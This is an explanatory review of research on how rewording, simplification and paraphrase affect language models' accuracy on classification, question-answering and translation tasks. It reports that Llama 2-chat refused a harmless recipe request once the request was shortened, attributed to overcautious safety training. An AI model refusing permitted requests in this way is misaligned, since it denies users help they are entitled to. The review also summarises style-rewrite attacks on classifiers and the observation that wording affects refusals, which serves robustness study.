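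On TL;DR, the models also wrote headlines, which the team compared with the real ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of the words two texts share in the same order. Cochrane's simplifications lowered the scores from 23–27 to about 17–20. ROUGE-L is biased against simplified input, because a headline based on simple text will probably share fewer words with one an editor wrote. However, an LLM judge's ratings of how well the headlines matched the real ones also fell, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 3. With GPT-4o-mini's simplifications, these ratings fell by 0.06 at most.

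### One reader's check of 216 pairs

Anschütz and colleagues argue that unfaithful simplification alone can't explain the drop, because only nine of 216 simplified texts (4%) no longer fitted their original label. A single reader, one of the study's authors and an expert in simple language, checked 12 texts from each English dataset as rewritten by every simplifier except DISSIM. The reader saw each simplification next to its original but didn't know which program had produced the simplification.

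The same reader found many errors that did not change the label. In one financial item, operating income rose from 600.3 to 696.4 million euros. In the simplified version, net profit "more than doubled" to 696.4 million euros. The item is still good news, but a question about the size of the increase would have a different answer.

Even if the check's result is accurate, faulty rewrites could still be the main cause of the average drop. The four models answered about 71% of the original items correctly, averaged over the three datasets. If 4.2% of the labels changed, and the models' answers on those items now counted as wrong, accuracy would fall by up to 3 points, close to the average drop of 3.2 points for the six simplifiers the reader checked.

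Faulty labels could therefore account for nearly all of the average drop, but only if they were concentrated in the sentiment data, where the average drop was 6.3 points, compared with 0.7 on AG News. The paper gives only a total for the nine changed labels, so it is unclear whether they were.

The check covers only 12 texts for each simplifier and dataset. Even if all 12 of Cochrane's financial sentences had kept their labels, the true rate of changed labels could be as high as 22%. A second reader would also help, particularly one who had not seen the originals, because someone who has just read the original can fill in missing information without noticing.

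### German and Russian

Simplification sometimes raised accuracy in the other two languages. The table shows the change in points for each simplifier, with an asterisk marking significant changes. The language-specific simplifier is DEplain for German and an unnamed model for Russian.

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy | Language-specific | MILES | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, nine topics | Aya Expanse 8B | 26.8% | +7.1* | +2.3* | +4.3* |
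| | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | −5.6* | −3.7* | +0.2 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 33.9% | +7.4* | −1.9 | +7.9* |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | −4.8* | +3.2* | +1.2 |
| German, twelve topics | Aya Expanse 8B | 49.7% | +3.5 | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | −1.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1% | 0.0 | −6.7* | +5.2* |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 77.7% | −7.8* | −2.1* | −1.6 |
| Russian, nine topics | Aya Expanse 8B | 32.0% | +4.9 | +8.4* | +14.3* |
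| | GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | +2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Seven of the nine significant gains came from models that had classified only 27–34% of the originals correctly. GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate model on all three datasets, had one significant gain and three significant losses. The largest gain, 14.3 points, was on the Russian dataset, which has only 203 articles, so it amounts to 29 articles.

The low starting scores may have little to do with reading ability. On the nine-topic German data, Llama 3.1 70B scored 17 points below the 8B model, a surprising result within one model family. The categories are newspaper sections, such as "Panorama", and the larger model may often have answered with a sensible topic that was not on the list. If simplified text led it to choose from the list more often, accuracy would rise even if the model did not understand the articles any better. An evaluator could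 test this by counting the answers that match no category.

Anschütz and colleagues suggest that models fit standard English too closely and are less tied to one style in languages they handle less well. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that weak performance leaves more room for improvement. The team had no automatic measures of meaning for German and Russian, and the human check covered only English. DEplain probably removed a lot of content, since the headlines that models wrote from its output scored about 60% lower on ROUGE-L.

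The researchers advise people to publish more text in simple language so that future models learn from it, but little evidence supports this advice. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), small models trained on simplified text did about as well on seven language-understanding tasks as models trained on ordinary text.

### Shorter instructions

All these experiments simplified the passage. *E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when users phrase the request itself differently. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests of the kind people give to chatbots, and reviewed all the new versions.

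In this study, "simplification" means using fewer words. The 200 instructions in this group shrank from an average of 47 words to 32. For example, "You are given a Python command and are required to convert it into Ruby" became "Convert a Python command into Ruby". The researchers told GPT-4 to keep as much of the original vocabulary as possible, so the words were not necessarily easier. A plain-language version might well be longer, because it would explain difficult terms.

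GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won.

| Model | Original instruction | Shortened instruction | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 69.0% | 62.3% | 6.7 |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 73.6% | 67.5% | 6.1 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 79.8% | 81.3% | −1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7 |
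| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 90.5% | 3.5 |

These models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. With 200 instructions, one point is only two instructions, so the drops of 2.0 points or less could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues also mention that GPT-4 favors longer answers, which may have contributed to the drops.

The study also includes paraphrased and colloquial instructions. The researchers sorted 600 instructions by length, then shortened the longest third, paraphrased the middle third and made the shortest third colloquial. The average drop was 4.1 points for shortening, 4.8 for paraphrasing and 6.5 for colloquial wording. These drops are hard to compare directly because each kind of rewrite used different instructions.

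Instructions in the colloquial group averaged 16 words before rewriting, half as many as the shortened instructions had after the cut. A short instruction has little context to make up for an unclear phrase, and the longest instructions probably ask for different things. Either difference could explain the larger drop for colloquial wording. A fair ranking would require applying all three kinds of rewrite to the same instructions.

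Many of the worst failures had little to do with understanding simple language. In one original prompt, a user who liked to have guests, collected recipes and wanted to try Georgian dishes asked for a kubdari recipe, and Llama 2-chat 7B provided one. When the prompt was shortened to "Can you provide a Kubdari recipe?", the model refused on the grounds that the dish belonged to a specific culture and that it had to avoid harmful information. The short version contains the whole request, so a faulty rewrite does not explain the refusal. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the safety training was overcautious or that the model had adapted too closely to the original wording of AlpacaEval.

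### When simplification helps

Developers of translation software have long simplified sentences on purpose to improve the output. Mehta, Azarnoush and colleagues (2020), in *Simplify-then-Translate*, built a simplifier for film and television subtitles as follows:

1. They took human translations of English subtitles into French, Italian, German and Spanish.
2. Google Translate turned these back into English. The results tended to be more literal than the original dialogue. In the paper's illustration, which uses Hindi, "jump in" becomes "take part".
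3. They trained a model to convert original lines into this more literal English.
4. They ran new lines through the model before giving them to Google Translate.

The translations improved for all seven target languages on BLEU, a measure of the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. For Bulgarian, the score rose from 14.9 to 16.6. The researchers then trained a second simplifier on Wikilarge, the collection of matched Wikipedia sentences. It lowered the score for all seven languages, from 17.7 to 11.9 for Hungarian. Wikipedia's descriptive sentences are a poor model for film dialogue, so a simplifier that suits one kind of text can make another worse. The Cochrane simplifier, which was trained on medical texts, may have failed on financial news for the same reason.

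Simpler input can help language models too. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, Ki and Carpuat (2025) compared 21 ways of rewriting English sentences before translating them into German, Russian and Chinese with TowerInstruct 7B, a model trained for translation. Among the methods that used no information about translation, only simplification improved overall quality. Their quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the source, the translation and a human reference. Simplification raised it from 0.898 to 0.907 for German, from 0.868 to 0.891 for Russian and from 0.794 to 0.802 for Chinese. One paraphrasing system lowered it by 0.05 to 0.07.

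These gains are small, and the score favours simplification because it compares each new translation with the simplified sentence. On a measure that uses only the human reference, quality improved slightly or stayed the same. Bilingual readers compared translations of 20 sentences per language. They preferred the new translations in German and Chinese, but in Russian they found the translations of the originals more fluent and more faithful.

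The easier a rewrite was to translate, the less of the original meaning it tended to preserve, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.66. Choosing between the original and the rewrite for each sentence produced the best results for all three languages. A program estimated the quality of both translations and used the rewrite only if its translation scored higher, which happened for 70–78% of sentences.

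These results are consistent with the drops on English classification tasks. A developer who wants better translations can try many simplifiers, keep the best one and reject its worst outputs. A robustness test measures how well the model handles rewrites that nobody selected to improve its results. The tasks also differ, because missing a nuance makes a translation slightly worse, while missing a decisive word makes a classifier's answer wrong.

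This is clearest in tasks that depend on details. *How May I Help You?* (Van, Tang and Surdeanu, 2021) tested simplification on language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Accuracy fell from 82.8% to 71.1% with the simplifier Access. In one example, Access turned "Tourism is not very big in Spain" into "Tourism is very big in Spain", which reversed the correct answer.

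With a second simplifier, accuracy fell to 33%, the level expected from guessing. Anschütz and colleagues (2024) cite this result as a drop of up to 50%. The result warrants caution because the second simplifier changed the sentences less than Access did. A technical fault, such as mismatched sentence pairs, would explain the drop better than the new wording would.

Van and colleagues got better results when they added simplified sentences to the training data and left the test questions unchanged. Accuracy on inference rose by about 0.6 points. Scores on a second task, identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related, rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

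### Text that was simple to begin with

Researchers can avoid faulty rewrites by comparing texts that people wrote at different levels of difficulty. *Examining the Robustness of Large Language Models across Language Complexity* (Zhang, 2025) did this with 182 texts in which middle-school students explained how they solved math problems. An OpenAI model converted the texts into embeddings, and four small classifiers used these to detect learning strategies, such as turning a problem into an equation.

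The study split the texts at the median of three complexity measures and compared the classifiers' performance on the two halves. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a text with the strategy above one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

The results were mixed. The classifier for describing a problem's context did better on texts with complex sentences (0.85 against 0.74), while the one for transforming information did better on texts with simple sentences (0.82 against 0.68). All four classifiers did slightly better on texts with more varied vocabulary. Each half contains only about 90 texts, and the study reports no significance tests, so some of these differences are probably noise.

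The design also cannot separate style from content. As Zhang notes, students who transform a problem often write equations, and the words around an equation tend to form simple sentences. The classifier may do better on these texts because the equations are easy to spot.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) found hardly any difference in readability between the financial exam questions that GPT models answered correctly and those they got wrong, and concluded that plainer passages are no easier for the models. This comparison has the same limitation, because a plainly written question may test a harder idea, which could hide an effect of wording.

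*Lost in Translation* (2026) examined the style of the answers. The models did not make many more grammatical errors when prompts were in weaker English, but they tended to mirror the prompt's vocabulary and organisation. People who write simply may therefore receive simpler answers, which may suit someone who wants plain language but not someone who needs help with a formal letter.

### How simple are the simplified texts?

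Several of the simplifiers in the 2025 experiment are older than today's chatbots. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (2025) warns that many poor simplifications in existing datasets come from dated systems and contain grammatical errors that modern language models rarely make. Some of the large drops may therefore be due to bad simplifications that few people would produce now.

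Modern language models, by contrast, often simplify too little. GPT-4o-mini raised the Flesch score of the financial news by only 6 points, while Cochrane raised it by 18. *Right at My Level* (2026) asked models to rewrite Wikipedia texts using only words at or below a given level for language learners, without leaving anything out. At A1, the beginner level, even GPT-5.2 raised vocabulary coverage only from 20.2% in the original texts to 45.1%.

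Small performance drops on text that a language model has simplified are therefore weak evidence that models handle real plain language well. The older simplifiers changed the text more but often damaged its meaning, so their large drops are also hard to interpret. None of the classification experiments used an equally extensive paraphrase as a baseline. No published test seems to measure accuracy on simplified English for a model released in 2026. The most informative test would use texts that trained plain-language writers produced for real readers, and would have a second group of people answer the same questions as the models.

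## Why do models react to wording?

Even a valid rewrite can lower accuracy for several reasons. Five explanations appear in the research, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the test questions | Accuracy drops on questions published before the model's training, but hardly on newer ones |
| It uses certain words or sentence patterns as cues | Accuracy drops on new questions too, and familiar patterns draw the usual answer even when the meaning changes |
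| The new wording splits into different units | Answers change even if only the splitting changes |
| Its training data contained little plain language | Simplification does more harm than an equally extensive paraphrase |
| Some phrasings lead it to refuse or to question the request | The drop disappears when such replies are left out |

More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Memorised questions

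A model that saw a test question during training may recall the answer only when the wording is the same. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, looked for signs of this using ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. Two small models each answered about 300 questions from each part, then answered them again after the other model had paraphrased them. The answer options stayed the same.

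| Model | Part of ARC | Original | Paraphrase | Drop in points (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Easy | 90% | 84% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Challenge | 89% | 83% | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Challenge | 75% | 69% | 6 |

These drops are probably not due to chance. A six-point drop is a net loss of about 18 of the 300 questions, which would be significant under McNemar's test unless correctness changed on more than 84 questions.

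The cause is much less clear. The automatic checks only tested whether a paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough, and manual inspection found some that added or omitted information. Navarro Carranza suggests memorisation or brittleness as the cause, but did not check whether the questions were in the training data. Even with perfect paraphrases, a model could show the same gap without ever having seen the questions if it depended on typical exam wording.

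*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tries to link such drops to leaked questions. A web search found 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions online with their answers. In a separate test, indirect wording lowered accuracy by 19.8 points in both law and ethics but by only 2.1 in history, and the paper argues that the most exposed subjects lost the most. The evidence for this is weak because it relies partly on leak rates for accounting and philosophy that are each based on nine questions. Science and mathematics also had the highest leak rate of the four subject groups, yet mathematics lost only 5.1 points.

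The same paper offers better evidence that models had seen some of the questions. The researchers hid one wrong answer option, told the models which option was correct and asked them to supply the missing one. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word in 14.2% of cases. Someone who had never seen the question could rarely do this, unless the options followed a pattern, such as a series of numbers.

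Models can also remember one wording better than another with the same meaning. *Hubble* (2025) deliberately inserted chosen texts into the training data of a set of models built for studying memorisation. When only one of two paraphrases was inserted, models began to assign it a higher probability than the other after as few as four copies. This result does not show how much such memory adds to benchmark scores.

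### Comparing old and new questions

A better test uses the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain nothing new. A model cannot have memorised questions published later. The evaluator rewords questions from before and after the cutoff in the same way and compares the two drops:

M = (drop on older questions) − (drop on newer questions)

Suppose accuracy drops by eight points on the older questions and three on the newer ones. Memorised wording could account for the difference, M, which is five points. The other three points must come from something else, such as faulty rewrites or a general sensitivity to wording.

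Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) published figures in *Test of Time* that can be used to calculate M. They turned dated news events from Wikipedia into multiple-choice questions and had OpenAI's o4-mini reword the questions but not the answer options. The table shows how much higher or lower accuracy was on events after the cutoff.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | M |
|---|---|---|---|
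| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 | 2.03 |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 | −4.99 | 2.60 |

M is positive for all three models, as expected if they memorise, but news is not ideal for this test. A model cannot know about later events, so it has fewer correct answers to lose on those questions, which alone could make M positive. Problems that a model can solve without having seen them would make a better test. Zhang and colleagues also reworded 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse after their cutoffs. After the rewording, the decline was no longer clear.

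The researchers conclude instead that a decline after the cutoff is an unreliable sign of leaked questions, because it depends on how the questions are made. When o4-mini wrote new questions based on mathematics and physics papers, eight models did slightly better on papers from after their cutoffs, by 2.19 points on average. When the researchers made questions by blanking out words in abstracts, most results showed a decline.

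Newer questions may also be harder or easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting, controls for this by giving the same questions to two models with different cutoffs. Questions from late 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. An evaluator could give both models the original and reworded versions of such questions. If the drop in performance on the reworded versions comes from memorisation, it should be larger for the model with the later cutoff.

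A small M does not prove that a benchmark is free of leaks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on items with the same content as test questions but different wording. This training raised scores even on other questions from the same benchmark. So a model trained on many versions of a question could pass a paraphrase test because of the leak.

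### Words and sentence patterns as cues

A model may learn that a word or sentence pattern usually goes with a certain kind of answer. It can then do well on familiar wording without fully using the meaning.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They trained OLMo 2 models of three sizes on simple facts, such as which country a place belongs to. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The table shows the models' accuracy after training.

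| Wording in the test | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, with words of opposite meaning | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Wording that belonged to another type of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Reversing the meaning of key words hardly changed accuracy, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning lowered it by 10 to 40 points. When the researchers filled the pattern with random words, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the models did not rely on the pattern alone.

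Ordinary training data do not tie each topic to one sentence pattern, so the effect should usually be weaker. Shaib and colleagues found mixed results in models they had not trained this way. When the sentence pattern came from another domain, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48%. On a language inference task, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%.

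Models may also handle common wording better than rare wording. *Adam's Law* (2026) proposes choosing the paraphrase with the most common words, using the geometric mean of the frequencies f of its K words:

Score = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

This could explain why unusual synonyms lower scores. Simplification should then help, because it replaces rare words with common ones, but in English it usually lowered accuracy. One reason may be that the score treats each word separately, so an odd phrase such as "normal mistake" can still score well.

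Anschütz and colleagues suspect that models see too little plain language during training, but their experiments lack the paraphrase baseline needed to test this. Training their own classifiers on simplified text reduced most of the performance drops, but this may only show that training on any style helps with that style. Their explanation also does not easily account for the gains on some German texts.

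### Different splitting of words

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The tokenizer may keep a common word whole but split a rarer synonym into several pieces. The model might then react to the unfamiliar pieces rather than the meaning.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models perform when the same text is split into tokens in unusual ways, so that "cat" could become "c", "a" and "t". With random splits, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance across 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B 73.1%.

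Qwen2.5 7B lost only about two points on each part of ARC when words were split into tokens at random, compared with six or seven points on Navarro Carranza's paraphrases. The settings differed, but tokenization probably explains little of the drop on paraphrases. It might matter more for OLMo 2, which lost about 37 points on each part with random splits, but these are much more disruptive than a paraphrase, whose words the tokenizer still splits in the standard way.

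How text is split into tokens clearly matters for some tasks. Regrouping the digits of ten-digit numbers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) covers 27 languages and finds that the effect of changing the split varies widely between languages, models and tasks, so results for English may not apply to other languages.

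### One extra word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change than a paraphrase, adding one word to the end of a question. The word was one of three kinds: a polite word such as "please", a random word such as "banana", or an insult from one of three levels of severity. Seven models answered 900 questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy, MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Answers were limited to one token. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

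| Model | No extra word | Polite | Random | Worst insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Random words lowered accuracy for all seven models, although the drop was not significant for Llama 3.2 1B. For six of the seven, random words lowered accuracy more than the mildest insults did, so tone cannot be the whole explanation.

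The effect depended heavily on the answer format. When the models could answer freely, most differences were no longer significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 79.4% without an extra word and 77.7% with a random one. Its score dropped more in the one-token test, and nearly three-quarters of that drop came from mathematics, where it had to give the result without writing out any steps.

The researchers also looked for changes inside three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B:

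1. They used transcoders, networks that imitate part of a model's calculations with features that are easier to interpret. One feature might respond mainly to "banana".
2. For each prompt, they measured how strongly each feature responded (its activation) and how much it contributed to the answer (its influence).
3. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least between versions of a question "core nodes", and the quarter that varied most "variant nodes".

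On ARC-Easy, adding a random word raised the activation of variant nodes by 155% and their influence by 55%. The influence of core nodes fell by 26%, but this drop was not significant, and core nodes still had almost twice the influence of variant nodes. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that extra words may draw computation away from stable reasoning.

The rise in activation follows partly from the definition of variant nodes as those whose activation changes with the added word. Influence is a fairer test, but the difference there was small. Averaged over all the benchmarks and added words, influence changed by 49% for variant nodes, 45% for randomly chosen nodes and 40% for core nodes. Many of the strongest features responded to the added word itself. The analysis therefore shows that the extra word changes the models' internal activity, but not that this change causes the wrong answers.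 To test that, researchers could suppress the variant nodes and see whether the correct answers return.

### Refusals

Refusals made up less than 2.2% of responses in this experiment, so they cannot explain the larger drops. But a model can hardly write a refusal in one token, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. Shaib and colleagues found that sentence patterns can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request, and Llama 2-chat refused a harmless request for a recipe after the request was shortened. Evaluators should therefore count refusals and replies that question the request separately from wrong answers.

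Two tests of newer models found that rewording the input changed their behaviour fairly little. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored information about a user, paraphrasing 50 samples changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate on one task from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, found no reliable change in four models on 262 checked paraphrases. Neither test measured whether factual answers were correct.

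### Training for consistency

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) built a benchmark of reworded questions and used part of it to train models to answer more consistently. The questions came from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA and MathQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question but left the options unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge model, then answered the original and both paraphrases with the options in eight orders.

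Choi called a version "perfectly correct" if the judge got it right in all eight orders. A question entered the benchmark only if one or two of its three versions were perfectly correct. This kept 10,274 of 31,610 questions, about a third, so error rates on RoParQ can't be applied to ordinary questions. Before this filtering, the judge's accuracy on general knowledge was 78.5% on the originals and 77.0% and 79.2% on the two sets of paraphrases. In mathematics it was 59.7% on the originals and 53.8% and 58.2% on the paraphrases.

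The selection also picks up errors unrelated to wording. Suppose the judge has a 95% chance of answering correctly in each order, whatever the wording, and its errors are independent. A version passes only if all eight answers are correct, which has a chance of 0.95⁸, or 66%. The chance that some but not all of the three versions pass is 1 − 0.66³ − 0.34³, or about 67%, so most such questions would enter the benchmark even though wording had no effect on them.

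*XParaCon*, the paper's measure of consistency, uses the accuracy on each version over the eight orders. The evaluator calculates the standard deviation of the three accuracies for each question and averages it over all questions:

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

A score of 2 means an average standard deviation of 25 points, and each one-point increase in the score halves that deviation. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of the ten models tested, partly because the benchmark consists of questions it answered inconsistently.

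In training, Choi had three small models restate each question, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer. The table shows the results on new benchmark questions before and after training.

| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics, accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
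| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six comparisons. In mathematics, they moved in opposite directions for two models. Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent.

Making a model's answers agree across wordings improves accuracy only when the model is usually right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in three wordings each, and answers 60 of them correctly in two wordings and the other 40 in only one. Its accuracy is 160 out of 300, or 53%. If it learned to always give its most frequent answer to each question, and its wrong answers to a question were always the same, its accuracy would rise to 60%. But if it had answered 40 questions correctly in two wordings and 60 in only one, the same change would lower its accuracy from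 47% to 40%.

The experiment also cannot show that paraphrases caused the gains. The models trained on correct answers to similar questions, which could raise accuracy by itself. In the final test, the trained models were prompted to paraphrase the question first, while the original models received an ordinary prompt. A fair comparison would give the original models the same prompt and train other copies on the same questions without paraphrases.

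### Reasoning and rephrasing

Other comparisons of reasoning models are also mixed. In RoParQ, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.38 on XParaCon for general knowledge and 4.41 for mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 3.43 and 5.16. But Claude wrote some of the paraphrases, which may have helped it.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares newer models with and without reasoning. The models scored recorded attempts to carry out an instruction, and the researchers varied the instruction's wording. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models within a family also tended to be more sensitive. The models were judging images, so these results may not apply to question answering.

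Rephrasing a question before answering it looks more promising, but the evidence is thin. Choi cites Deng and colleagues (2024), who reported more reliable answers across a range of tasks when one model rephrased a question and another answered it. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) estimates how much five models could gain on 120 tasks from particular kinds of rewording. Users may not get these gains in practice, because they don't know in advance which wording will work best.

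A model that rephrases a question can lose a condition or change a technical term, like the programs that make test rewrites. Keeping the original question in the prompt, as was done for the trained models in RoParQ, reduces this risk because the model can still check the exact wording.

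## When does a drop count as a failure of the model?

On a strict view, a model fails whenever its answer changes after a rewrite that was meant to keep the question's meaning. Anschütz and colleagues took this view in 2024 and counted every changed label against the classifier. Critics reply that a drop may instead be due to the rewrite, the grader, chance or a problem with the original score.

### The case for the strict view

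The strict view relies on people being able to understand both versions. In Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment, readers of the human simplifications correctly answered only two fewer of the 180 questions than readers of the originals. Agrawal and Carpuat also cite a study of 483 Japanese students of English (Long and Ross, 1993), in which those who read simplified or expanded texts scored higher than those who read the originals. If ordinary readers can find the answer in either version, a dependable model should find it too, because users can't know which of two clear wordings the model handles better.

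However, people may answer individual questions differently in the two versions even when the averages are similar. Agrawal and Carpuat usually collected one answer per question and version, so the gap of two questions could be the net result of many losses and gains. When a second person answered the questions on six of the passages, agreement was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Readers answered 93% of questions correctly when the passage contained the exact words of the answer, perhaps partly because passages that keep those words also keep the fact needed to answer.

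Perfect consistency is therefore an unfair standard for a model. A better standard is the drop in people's scores on the same rewrites. Readers lost 3.9 points on ChatGPT's simplifications, so a model that lost four points there would have done about as well as they did. Readers lost 58 points on the output of Keep it Simple, so a large drop there would reveal very little about a model.

### Rewrites that change the correct answer

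Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, tested how often a change of style could mislead a classifier. The attack worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a text that the classifier had labelled correctly.
2. A program rewrote it in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics.
3. The classifier labelled each new version.
4. The program kept generating versions until the label changed or it had used up 50 attempts.

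On a set of film reviews, the attack succeeded against three classifiers in 91–96% of cases. The researchers then asked three people whether 200 of the successful rewrites kept the original sentiment. By majority vote, only 49.5% did. Two older methods did worse, at 43% for a program that changed sentence structure and 3% for one that altered a numerical representation of the sentence. When a rewrite changes the sentiment, the classifier's new label may well be correct.

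These percentages do not show how often style transfer changes the sentiment in general, because the sample contained only rewrites that had changed the classifier's label, and faulty rewrites are more common among those. Suppose that 10% of all rewrites reverse the sentiment and that a classifier labels 90% of texts correctly in any style. Out of 100 rewrites, the classifier correctly changes its label for nine of the ten that reverse the sentiment and wrongly changes it for nine of the other 90. Half of these 18 apparent failures come from faulty rewrites, although only 10% of all the rewrites are faulty.

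The other half are real mistakes by the classifiers, so faulty rewrites explain only part of the drop. If 49.5% of the successful attacks on each classifier were valid, the attack caused a real error on about 45–48% of the reviews. The rate for a single rewrite would be lower, since the program had up to 50 attempts. In one example, a review called a film an "eye-opener" for anyone unfamiliar with its subject. The tweet version had much the same meaning, but the classifier switched from positive to negative.

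### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Many single-word replacements are not synonyms in context, even though replacing single words seems safer than changing the whole style. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 news items altered by a program called PWWS. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, but ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would keep the meaning, but "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in another sense.

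PWWS replaced 26,600 words, 20.2% with a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym in the wrong sense. Another 3.8% became a different form of the same word, often with a grammatical error. Chiang and Lee also examined three other methods, one that looks for words with similar embeddings and two that use the language model BERT. These methods' lists of 30 candidates contained, on average, between 0.08 and 0.22 synonyms in the right sense.

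Automatic filters miss many of these errors. Chiang and Lee tested whether the similarity of two words' embeddings could distinguish synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong sense. This method scored 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1. Comparing whole sentences worked no better, because replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, a grammar checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text.

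These results don't mean that the correct answer changed for three-quarters of the items. The task was to sort news into four topics, and a sports report with several odd words is usually still about sport. Chiang and Lee used a program to decide which sense of a word each sentence used, and they did not have people judge the replacements. WordNet also separates closely related senses, so a word listed under another sense sometimes still fits.

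A classifier that moves a garbled sports report to the business section has made a mistake, but few users would write such a text. Chiang and Lee conclude that these rewrites should not be used to measure a model's weaknesses because they are not reasonable inputs. Their argument is convincing for tests meant to represent real users, but a test of whether a classifier relies on single words could still use the rewrites if people confirm the topic.

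Small error rates per word also add up. PWWS replaced six or seven words per item, so even if each replacement had a 95% chance of being right, more than a quarter of the items would contain at least one wrong word. An evaluator who replaces words throughout a benchmark therefore has to check whole questions.

### How large a drop can changed labels explain?

Let v be the share of rewrites whose correct answer has changed. A perfect model would give a new answer to all of them, and a grader using the old key would mark each one wrong. The model's accuracy would appear to fall by v, and its prediction change rate would also be v. No model can lose more than this through correct behaviour on changed labels:

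largest drop from changed labels = v

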